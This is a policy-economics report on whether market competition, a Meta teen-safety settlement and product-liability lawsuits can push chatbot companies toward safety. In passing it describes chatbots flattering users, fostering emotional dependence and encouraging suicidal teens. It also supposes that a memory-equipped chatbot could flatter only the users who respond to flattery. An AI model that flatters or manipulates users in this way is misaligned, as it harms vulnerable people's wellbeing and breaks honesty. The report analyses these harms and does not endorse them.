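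Weakening the incumbent can also backfire when many users are rational. Suppose 65% are rational, and the incumbent would earn 3.5 from maximal harm but 4 from moderating, so it moderates. If a slightly stronger entrant forces it to moderate further and earn 3.7, users benefit. But if keeping rational users against a much stronger entrant would leave it earning 3, the incumbent gives up on them and switches to maximal harm.

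Awareness campaigns turn naive users into rational ones, which reduces harm but can increase concentration. If a campaign raises the rational share from 50% to 70%, a maximally harmful feed earns the incumbent only 3, so it makes its feed less harmful. It then wins back the users who had left, and its market share rises from half to the whole market. Users are better off at that point. But an entrant with no users may close, leaving the incumbent a monopolist that is free to return to the more harmful feed that yields 6.

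A legal limit on harmful content changes the same comparison by making maximal harm less profitable. If half the users were rational, a limit that held engagement to 7 units would cut the return from exploiting naive users to 3.5. The incumbent would earn 4 by moderating, so it would moderate and again end up with the whole market.

Banchio and colleagues also prove that, for any given set of preferences, users do better in an equilibrium where everyone chooses the incumbent than in one where some have moved to the entrant. A market share of 100% can therefore be a sign that the incumbent is behaving well. But it does so only because the entrant is ready to take its customers, so the result does not justify letting the incumbent buy the entrant. The best outcome, with no harmful content, can arise only if the incumbent has no advantage and enough users are rational.

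The share of rational users needed to make the incumbent moderate depends on how much extra time people spend on harmful content. In one of the paper's numerical examples, people stay only a third longer on a completely harmful feed than on a harmless one, so the extra time doesn't make up for losing even a modest number of users. The incumbent in that example moderates once about 14% of users are rational. Banchio and colleagues chose those parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

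### When one company makes the model and another sells the chatbot

Competition works differently on harms that cost the seller money. A travel agency that rents a language model for its customer service may lose business, or pay a fine, if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example in an economic model where one provider develops the language model and several competing firms pay to use it.

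The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add more safety training before it competes for customers. Extra training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The firms bear the whole cost of accidents, but the provider still has some reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

Under these assumptions, competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Each firm counts those sales as a gain, although they have only moved from one firm to another within the industry.

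Adding firms doesn't necessarily increase safety, because each new competitor also reduces the others' sales, and a firm with fewer customers saves less by preventing accidents. The following figures come from Tsoy's formulas. They assume that the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, that doubling safety training halves the avoidable accident costs, and that the provider's training leaves the firms with a reason to add their own. With two firms, each chooses about 15% more safety training than would maximise industry profit. With five firms, each chooses about 53% more than would maximise industry profit, but about 17% less than each firm chose when there were two.

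The provider may invest too little in safety training, because it has to share the benefits of a safer model with the firms when they negotiate fees. The firms would gain if they all paid it to do more, but each bargains separately. With enough customers, the provider can still find it worthwhile to do enough safety training that the firms don't need to add any.

The assumption about who bears accident costs matters less than it might seem, because if a regulator moved part of the existing costs from the firms to the provider, the provider would recover them through higher fees and safety investment would stay the same. New penalties usually increase investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, they mainly lower everyone's profits, which can reduce investment.

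It matters far more that accidents cost somebody in the industry money. Flattery may bring in revenue, and it may cost the seller nothing unless a customer leaves or sues. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on everyday errors that more training can reduce. The model is therefore a better guide to bad advice from a travel agency than to emotional dependence on a companion chatbot.

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) find that rules meant to increase competition can reduce investment in quality. They model two firms that adapt the same provider's AI system with their own data, as companies do when they build AI assistants for lawyers. Each firm decides how much data to use, which determines the quality of its product, and then sets a price.

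Rules that make prices easier to compare push both firms to charge less. Each new customer then brings in less money, so the firms have less reason to improve the product. The provider partly offsets this by charging less for the extra training. Consumers still benefit overall when computing and data preparation are expensive, but when these are cheap, quality falls so much that consumers are worse off despite the lower prices. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a rule that helps consumers today could later leave them worse off.

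Rules that make quality easier to compare always help consumers in this model. Qian and colleagues give the example of US action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" able to replace human expertise. But the model covers only quality that buyers recognise and want, which would include safety features they value. If buyers mistake flattery for quality, stronger competition on quality could lead to more flattery.

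### The chatbot market in late 2026

ChatGPT no longer has most of the market by number of users, as Hale (2026) reported in June in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. According to figures from the app-data company Sensor Tower, cited in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market with 1.1 billion users, Gemini had 27.7% with 662 million, and Claude had 10.3% with 245 million. No other company reached 5%.

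The market is still highly concentrated. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Sensor Tower's market share figures give an index a little over 3,000, and the US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

ChatGPT's lead is much larger when measured by how often people use it. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). By that measure the concentration index would be above 6,500.

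Both shares can be right. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but adds 70 sessions a week to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. Models of competition for attention are about how much people use a product, which sessions reflect better than user counts do. ChatGPT looks like the dominant incumbent in Banchio and colleagues' model when measured by sessions, but like the largest of three strong competitors when measured by users.

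Neither figure shows how many people use several chatbots. Sensor Tower's percentages match each service's share of about 2.4 billion users, a total we get by adding up every service's users, so a person with two chatbots counts twice. The number of separate people could be anywhere from 1.1 billion, if everyone who uses another chatbot also uses ChatGPT, to 2.4 billion, if nobody uses more than one. This gap is serious because the harmful kind of competition in Ichihashi and Kim's model depends on people dividing their time among several services.

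The falling share doesn't show how many people switch, either. Sessions across the six chatbots grew by 37% in a year, so Gemini and Claude may have gained mostly by attracting new users. Monavista Daily says people choose Gemini because it works well with Google's other services and Claude because it is useful for work. It also says advertising has irritated ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't list safety among the reasons for people's choices.

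Changing chatbots costs little money, particularly for people on free plans. But some people in Moore and colleagues' study were so attached to one chatbot that a rival's product would be a poor substitute, so leaving is probably hardest for those at greatest risk.

Few companies can challenge ChatGPT with a leading model of their own, but a start-up can rent one and launch a companion app. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs more than $100 million. Adapting an existing model costs far less.

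### Which model fits

ChatGPT's users have good alternatives, so OpenAI isn't the monopolist that O'Grady and Scott Morton describe. Their point that users can't judge safety applies to chatbots at least as strongly as to social media. A feed shows many people similar posts, which outsiders can study, but each chatbot conversation is private and different. Users would still be unable to judge safety if OpenAI lost its lead.

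Ichihashi and Kim's model gives some reason for optimism for now, because the time people spend with chatbots is still growing and companies can gain more of it without taking it from one another. If that growth stops and people settle into using several chatbots, each company will have more to gain from luring users away from the others, and competition will be more likely to do harm.

The model by Banchio and colleagues fits general-purpose chatbots most closely, because it has a leading firm with weaker rivals and allows some users to overlook the harm. Its predictions depend on what share of users would leave a chatbot because it was harmful, which nobody has measured. That share may be low, since people who mistake flattery for fairness, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did, won't leave because of it. The reward for exploiting users could also be large, if romantic messages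 cause the longer conversations that followed them in Moore and colleagues' chat logs.

In the five-model test with a delusional user, OpenAI's newest model was safer than Google's and xAI's, although the economic model predicts that the incumbent will be more harmful than its rival when most users are naive. OpenAI may have decided that moderation keeps more customers. It was also facing lawsuits, which the economic model leaves out and which make harm more expensive for the company that families sue most often.

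Chatbots also differ from the platforms in the model in that they can treat each user differently, which could matter more. In the model, rational users protect naive ones because a platform that wants to keep the rational users has to moderate for everybody. Banchio and colleagues note that if a platform can sort people by visible characteristics, it plays a separate game for each group. A chatbot with a memory can sort people far more finely. It could be candid with someone who complains about flattery and flatter someone who responds to it, and training on user feedback might produce this behaviour without anybody at the company intending it. Users who object would then get a better product for themselves without improving it for anyone else.

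Another of the paper's extensions may describe attachment better than the assumption that users are naive. In it, every user understands the harm, but addiction, fear of missing out or switching costs keep some captive to the incumbent. The incumbent exploits the captive users and lets the others leave if the captive group is large, but moderates to keep everyone if it is small. If memory and emotional attachment make more users captive over time, a company that behaves well now could find it profitable to stop.

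Adding another general-purpose chatbot would probably do little to reduce flattery or dependence. Merging the existing ones wouldn't reliably help either, because a monopolist also exploits its users when most of them are naive. Competition should do more to fix faults that customers notice, such as invented references. It should also help when the buyer is a business that pays for its chatbot's mistakes, until there are so many rivals that each firm is too small to invest.

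Competition seems least likely to improve safety in companion apps. Start-ups can enter the market cheaply, and people use these apps for affection, so few users are likely to leave because a chatbot is too affectionate. This resembles the top row of the table for Banchio and colleagues' model, where the leading firm chooses maximal harm with or without a rival.

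## What happens when one company makes its product safer and its rivals do not?

A company that makes its chatbot safer protects the users who stay. Others may leave because of the change, and some of them will switch to a chatbot without that protection. This is called displacement, and in bad cases it can cancel the benefit of the fix.

Suppose a chatbot causes 10 serious harms a year per 100,000 users. The company fixes it and the rate falls to 2, but the most popular substitute causes 15. If a share f of the users leaves for the substitute, the yearly harm per 100,000 original users becomes:

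2 × (1 − f) + 15 × f = 2 + 13f

The fix lowers total harm if 2 + 13f is below 10, so f must be below 8/13, or about 62%. In general, the break-even share is (harm before − harm after) ÷ (harm on the substitute − harm after).

| Users who leave | Harm rate among those who stay | Harm per 100,000 original users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 2 | 7.2 |
| 62% | 2 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 2 | 12.4 |

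The company could truthfully report the same success in every row, because its own records cover only the people who stayed.

If the substitute is no worse than the original product was, the fix can't increase total harm even if every user leaves. Some who leave may give up chatbots altogether. If half do and come to no harm, the average rate of harm among those who leave drops from 15 to 7.5, and the fix again reduces total harm however many people leave.

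The formula assumes that the people who leave are typical users, which is doubtful. Suppose 10% of users are deeply attached to the chatbot and suffer 55 harms per 100,000, while the other 90% suffer 5. The average is still 10. The fix cuts these rates by 80%, to 11 and 1, while the substitute's rates are 50% higher than the original ones, at 82.5 and 7.5. If all the attached users leave and everyone else stays, total harm is 9.15 per 100,000, compared with the 3.3 that the simple formula gives when a tenth of users leave. Their departure cancels almost nine-tenths of the reduction in harm that the fix would achieve if everyone stayed. A company that makes its chatbot less affectionate should expect to lose deeply attached users first.

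To apply the formula to a real case, researchers would need to count harm the same way before and after the change. They would also need a comparison group, because some people leave every month anyway. They would then need to follow the people who left and count harm among them, not among the substitute's usual customers. Many people use several chatbots and may shift some of their hours without leaving any, so f may have to be a share of time. A company can't do most of this alone, but a panel of volunteers who let researchers log their use of all their apps could provide much of the data.

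### Three chatbot withdrawals

Character.AI, the companion-chatbot company, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. It had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than 10% were minors, so the change affected up to 2 million people. Teenagers who can't chat on the app can't be harmed by chatting on it, so the rate of harm after the fix is 0. The break-even share is then the old rate divided by the substitute's rate, or 67% with the figures above. This holds only if the company can tell who is under 18, because a 15-year-old who passes for an adult can keep chatting on the app and stays at the old rate.

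OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested strongly, and it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

In this case the nearest substitute was OpenAI's own newer model. ChatGPT-5 had done better than GPT-4o in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, so people who simply carried on in the app probably ended up with a safer model. The 0.1% who went on choosing the old model for months are more worrying, because they are likely to be unusually attached to it and developers with API access could still offer it to them without ChatGPT's safeguards.

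Withdrawing a feature can also cause harm. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app soon stopped engaging in erotic role-play. Some users described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. Some users moved to rival apps. In late March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The formula should include the distress of both the users who stayed and those who left.

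OpenAI and Replika both reversed their changes within weeks. Neither would have needed to lose many users before doing so, because a company loses a subscriber's fees when that subscriber switches to a rival, even if the rival's product is worse for the subscriber.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws that require pornography sites to check ages have let researchers measure how users move from sites that comply to sites that don't. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (David Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in American states with and without these laws. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos, the largest that didn't, rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%.

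These percentages have different starting points, so they don't give the share of people who switched. They also measure searches, not visits, and don't distinguish adults who disliked the check from children it was meant to stop. But the laws covered both sites, and people moved towards the one that didn't comply. A rule that applies to a whole market can still push users to rivals if only some companies obey it.

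### The Meta settlement of August 2026

The clearest attempt to deal with displacement in advance comes from social media. On August 18, 2026, a trial opened in Oakland, California, in which four states accused Meta of harming children through Facebook and Instagram. Meta had already lost two high-profile cases that spring, according to *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026). Eight days into the trial, it settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

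Part of the deal depends on what Meta's competitors do. Meta (2026) lists these terms in its announcement:

| | Agreed now | If rivals adopt the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram together | 1 hour per app |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long both last | 5 years | 10 years |
| Payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

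The stricter daily limit is less strict than it looks, because a teenager who splits two hours equally between Facebook and Instagram could still do so, though one who uses only Instagram would lose half the allowance.

Teenagers need a parent's permission to turn the daily limit off. Meta will also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes by default, and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's recommendation system hasn't personalised. Direct messages and videos of 22 minutes or more are exempt from the time limits. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, though its reports to the states will apparently be confidential.

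The published totals differ mainly because some include a separate settlement with Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and the Texas settlement at more than $1 billion, for a total of roughly $18 billion. Meta uses the larger total and lists Texas among the participants.

Texas may also explain why the guaranteed sums differ. Gioino (2026), in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*, collected the figures that officials gave on the day. The District of Columbia's attorney general counted $12.1 billion as guaranteed and $5 billion as conditional, while Meta gave $12.7 billion and $5.3 billion. The differences of $0.6 billion and $0.3 billion are about what Texas would add if its money followed the same 70–30 split. Some figures do not fit, because Connecticut gave the guaranteed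 sum as $12.19 billion, and California used Meta's $12.7 billion but gave a total of $17 billion.

Half of the conditional $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and half on TikTok. To release its half, each company must introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay the states. According to Meta's announcement, each company's payment must match the 30% figure, but *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) describes a single matching sum split between the two. Connecticut's attorney general also named Snapchat as a condition, but Meta does not.

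According to Bansal and Hendrix, a rival can meet the product conditions through a settlement or similar commitment, a law that imposes equivalent duties, or verified voluntary compliance. Under the contract, the condition of industry-wide adoption can lapse if a similar new app gains at least 5 million teenage users and holds them for at least 30 minutes a day over four months, even if all of today's companies have agreed to the product conditions.

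Meta says it is doing all this because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". It has also used this idea to defend itself in court. Jess Nall, a litigator who has defended technology companies, told Gioino that Meta has long argued that nobody can prove it caused a teenager's harm, because teenagers use several platforms. In the government's antitrust case, which Meta won, the company presented TikTok and YouTube as "fierce competitors for users' time and attention", according to the U.S. District Court's opinion (2025). The claim may still be true, but Meta does not claim that all the restricted use moves to equally harmful apps. If it all did, Meta's limits would achieve nothing until its rivals adopted limits too.

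The clause makes commercial sense in the two-firm game. A company earns 2 if it restrains itself alone and 5 if its rival does the same, so it can afford to pay somebody to get the rival to join it. Meta has offered the states up to $5.3 billion to do this. It keeps that money if they fail, which partly offsets the cost of being restrained alone.

Gioino contrasts this with the 1998 tobacco settlement, which reduced the participating companies' payments if they lost market share to companies that had stayed out. The two deals have more in common than she suggests, because in both the company that signs pays less when others hold out. The important difference is that the tobacco reduction depended on a measured loss of customers, while Meta keeps its $5.3 billion even if no teenagers leave Instagram for TikTok.

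### How much a limit on one company can reach

Lauren Hale, a sleep researcher at Stony Brook University, and her colleagues estimated the reach of the settlement in a research letter that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published on November 25. They took records of teenagers' app use from a large American study of child development and applied Meta's new rules to them in retrospect. Facebook and Instagram accounted for only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on the five major platforms. Spangler reports the other results:

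| | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on a heavy day | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users whom the night-time block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use prevented on a very late night | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Late-night notifications blocked | 9 | 25 |

Hale calls the estimates an outer limit on how much use the rules could remove. Nobody was restricted when the researchers collected the data, so the estimates don't show how much of that use would move elsewhere. A teenager who loses 58 minutes of Instagram might spend all of that time on TikTok or none of it.

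Even if every company signed, the agreement might not achieve what the right-hand column suggests. A teenager who spends 50 minutes a day on each of five apps is online for more than four hours without reaching a one-hour limit on any of them. To prevent that, the companies would have to tell one another, or a phone's operating system, how long each teenager had been online.

Displacement probably matters differently for sleep than for other harms. A minute on TikTok at one in the morning keeps a teenager awake about as much as a minute on Instagram, so Meta's night-time block is unlikely to make sleep worse, but it could easily make no difference. The apps may differ much more in their content about eating disorders, for example, and a teenager who switched could end up worse off.

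Many of the provisions start in 2027. Researchers could then use the same kind of app records to see where the time goes, especially if they compare teenagers in participating states with those in Florida, which is still fighting Meta in court.

### Whether the rivals have joined

Swift (2026) reported on August 28 that YouTube, TikTok and Snap had said nothing in the days after Meta's settlement was announced. North Carolina's attorney general said the state would be "happy to take them to court" if they refused similar protections (Axios, *Meta settlement gives social media its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). On November 25, Spangler still described all three as outside the settlement.

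TikTok settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million up front, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). Alabama gets another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok too. Some of the wording is identical to Meta's agreement, but Keller, a scholar of platform regulation, considers TikTok's product commitments pretty weak by comparison.

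Meta's clause pays states to bring in its competitors, while TikTok's pays Alabama if other states come to terms with TikTok. These incentives may conflict because Meta's conditional money requires obligations "substantively equivalent" to its own. A state that accepts weaker terms from TikTok may get a quick payment but give up part of the larger one from Meta. A weak TikTok deal could also loosen Meta's obligations in that state. Bansal and Hendrix report that if another company settles comparable claims on better terms, the state must give Meta the same treatment.

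### Objections to the deal

Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials "a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors". She calculates that the attorneys general in the main agreement get an average of $235 million now and $333 million if all the conditions are met, so nearly $100 million apiece depends on companies that were not part of the case. An attorney general who thinks TikTok needs a different remedy, such as changes to its recommendations instead of a time limit, could now lose the state money by asking for it.

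California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answers that the harm is "an industry-wide problem" and that the states won't be satisfied until they have dealt with the entire industry. Connecticut's attorney general noted that all three rivals already faced state actions or investigations. That explains well why the states would pursue TikTok without a bounty, but not why Meta should help set the terms. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that the rivals are still free to refuse.

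Keller also objects that the public has no real opportunity to challenge such deals, which can impose restrictions that would be unconstitutional as laws. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, points to a California law that restricted minors' view of like counts. A federal appeals court provisionally blocked the law, but the settlement now hides those counts by default. The settlement's defenders can reply that Meta agreed to it freely. Kosseff doubts this because Meta had warned that it could be liable for up to $1.4 trillion, and he adds that Meta can't give away its users' rights. The usual alternative is legislation, but Bond notes that online child safety bills have repeatedly failed in Congress.

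The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects most to the age checks. Meta has to assess adults as well to find the teenagers, which EFF (2026) sees as a threat to everyone's privacy and anonymity. New users whose age Meta hasn't assessed after 14 days get a teenager's account, whatever age they give. Within two years, Meta must mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The settlement doesn't limit how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers, though those adults can appeal. EFF also objects that teenagers can loosen many of the restrictions only by linking their account to a parent's, which lets the parent see who they are in contact with.

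The case for age checks is that without them a teenager could escape every limit by claiming to be 18. This would be displacement within the same app, from a restricted account to an unrestricted one. Some of it will happen even with age checks. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) quotes an expert who expects determined teenagers to find ways around the rules. If YouTube and TikTok join the deal, teenagers will have fewer places to go, but EFF's objection will also grow stronger because more of the apps adults use will estimate their age.

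Other critics suspect that common rules benefit Meta. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, calls the deal an attempt to constrain its two main rivals. Critics usually argue that a big company can spread the cost of compliance over more users, which gives Meta an advantage over small start-ups but not over Google, which can afford an age check just as easily. Hale's data suggest a better reason for suspicion. Meta's apps take up less than a fifth of these teenagers' time on the five platforms, and few of them would reach its two-hour limit, so Meta gives up fairly little. Industry-wide limits would also apply to its competitors' apps, which take up more than four-fifths of that time. The rules could still protect teenagers even if they hurt Meta's competitors.

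The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, argues that the settlement removes features such as like counts but leaves alone the business model that led Meta to build them. It estimates the settlement's yearly cost at roughly ten days of Meta's profit. A two-hour daily limit does affect that business model slightly, because a more compelling feed can't gain Meta any more time that day from a teenager who is already certain to reach the limit. But if only 7.7% of teenagers would ever reach it, Meta has the same reason as before to hold the attention of the rest.

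The national deal also does less about chatbots than New Mexico has done alone. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the deal lacks the direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors that New Mexico won in court. The deal also doesn't cover companion chatbots made by other companies, so a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram at 9 p.m. can open one instead. That switch probably wouldn't count under the clause about newcomers, because the clause includes only apps that work like the existing social networks.

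## Can lawsuits over defective products change the incentives of a whole industry?

States won concessions from Meta by suing it, and families and state governments are now bringing similar claims against chatbot companies. Most of these suits concern one company's product. But if a court makes that company pay for a design its rivals also use, the rivals have reason to expect to be sued too, and the design becomes less profitable for all of them.

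### What a plaintiff has to prove

Product liability is the law on when a company must pay for injuries its products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, so the details vary. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. Many states apply strict liability to design defects, which means an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger that the company knew or should have known about and didn't disclose. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Negligence law covers services as well as products, which will matter if courts decide that a chatbot is a service.

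Under the consumer-expectations test, one of two that courts usually apply to defective designs, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test works well when a chatbot helps a child plan his death, because nobody expects that from a homework tool. It is harder to apply when a user gradually becomes delusional, because most people have no settled idea of what a chatbot should do after 500 messages from someone with a grand theory.

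Under the risk-benefit test, courts weigh a design's dangers against its advantages and consider whether a safer design was feasible. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a safer design existed. The safer design the Raines propose is a chatbot that ends conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could argue that ending a conversation with a suicidal person is also dangerous.

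Engineers can't remove a language model's tendency to flatter and leave the rest of the model unchanged, the way they could replace a bad ignition switch in a car. OpenAI ran into this problem when it withdrew its April 2025 update. But plaintiffs can use a competitor's chatbot as evidence that a safer design was feasible. Each company that makes a safer chatbot therefore weakens its rivals' defence, which is one way a claim about a single product can affect the whole market.

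The company's motive matters less than the complaints might suggest. A design is equally defective whether the company chose it to beat Google or made a mistake. Motive matters mainly for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. A jury could award the Raines compensation without deciding whether competition contributed to Adam's death.

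### How damages enter a company's calculations

Suppose a chatbot feature earns a company $40 million and causes $100 million of harm. A company that always had to pay for the harm would lose $60 million on the feature, so it would drop it. If it has to pay only with probability p, its expected cost is $100 million × p, which exceeds $40 million only when p is above 40%. The threshold changes with the size and timing of the payment:

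| What the company pays if it loses | Chance of paying above which it drops the feature |
|---|---|
| The full $100 million at once | 40% |
| The full $100 million five years later, discounted at 10% a year | 64% |
| Half the harm | 80% |
| Ten times the harm | 4% |

The last row is close to the practical maximum because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

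The chance that a company pays for the harm its chatbot causes can be very low. Suppose a feature earns $40 million and causes $100 million in harm. If half the victims suspect the chatbot, a fifth of those sue, and 60% of those who sue win or settle, the company can expect to pay for 6% of the harm, or $6 million.

Even so, weak liability can make a cheap safeguard worth adopting. Suppose the company could spend $3 million on a change that prevents $80 million of the harm without reducing the feature's earnings. If expected damages are 6% of the harm, the change saves the company $4.8 million, so it makes the change. We should therefore expect lawsuits to produce crisis messages and parental controls long before they lead a company to give up a profitable feature.

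The Center for Humane Technology bases its case for liability on these incentives. It wants the law to treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for the harm their systems cause, so that a company no longer gains by cutting safety work to launch first. Expected damages would act as the penalty in the two-firm game.

That works only if both companies expect to pay. Neither a jury's verdict nor a settlement binds other courts. But rivals still become more afraid of having to pay, because lawyers have learned which arguments and documents persuade a jury, and a large award attracts more lawyers. If plaintiffs mostly sue the market leader, though, smaller rivals may reasonably think they can carry on as before.

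### The chatbot cases up to December 2026

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company's chatbots had abused him sexually and emotionally and that the defendants had released them recklessly, Futurism reports. Her suit was mainly about the chatbots' features, but the recklessness claim also concerned how the companies did business.

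Character.AI's defence, which George Mason University (2026) reproduces, compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment protects harmful speech, and that product liability law covers neither services nor "intangible content and ideas".

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. She treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations, and she said only that she wasn't prepared to call its output speech at that stage. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) overstates this in reporting that she ruled the chatbot a product under Florida law and its output unprotected by the First Amendment. She also kept Google in the case. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, she found the complaint had sufficiently alleged that Google gave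 Character.AI significant help while knowing of the dangers. If other courts follow her, an investor or supplier could be liable for some of the harm caused by a start-up's design.

Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Character.AI had announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s five months after her ruling. The lawsuit was probably one reason for the ban, but regulators were also putting pressure on the company.

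The Raines blame both a feature of ChatGPT and OpenAI's motive for releasing it. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. In its defence, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

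Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', so that one judge could handle their shared questions (the number is from National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also a defendant.

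By December there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His family alleges that ChatGPT steered him into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death when he asked in late March 2026 whether he should kill himself. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the month before, so this case can't be only about that model. A lawyer who filed suits alongside the Habibs' told Tech Justice Law (2026) that the suits are evidence that "the AI arms race must be stopped", but the legal claims allege defects and negligence at one company.

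OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. Judges in earlier social media cases took different approaches to this question. In 2023, a California judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product. That same year, a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each feature resembled something the law already treats as a product. Under her approach, a missing age check or an ineffective parental control could be a product defect even if the conversation itself isn't a product. Flattery is harder to classify because it reaches the user only as words, but the families say it is a design choice that OpenAI trained into the model.

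The speech defence depends on the same difficulty. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a supporter of the defence who objects to juries imposing liability for harm that only "a tiny fraction of the audience" commits. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replies in the same article that output can be speech and still lack constitutional protection. She notes that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. The objection is stronger for a novel, which is the same for every reader, than for a chatbot that writes its replies for one person who has just said he wants to die.

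Other cases test how far responsibility extends beyond the user. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The decision concerned whether the case should wait for the state proceedings, not whether ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning.

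On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT "to keep users hooked into conversations by any means" because more use brings more training data and a higher market value, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

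Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land reports. At the maximum, penalties for 4,000 violations would equal the $40 million that the feature in the example earns. A state suing over deceptive marketing also doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, so it can sue over harms that no single family could win a case over.

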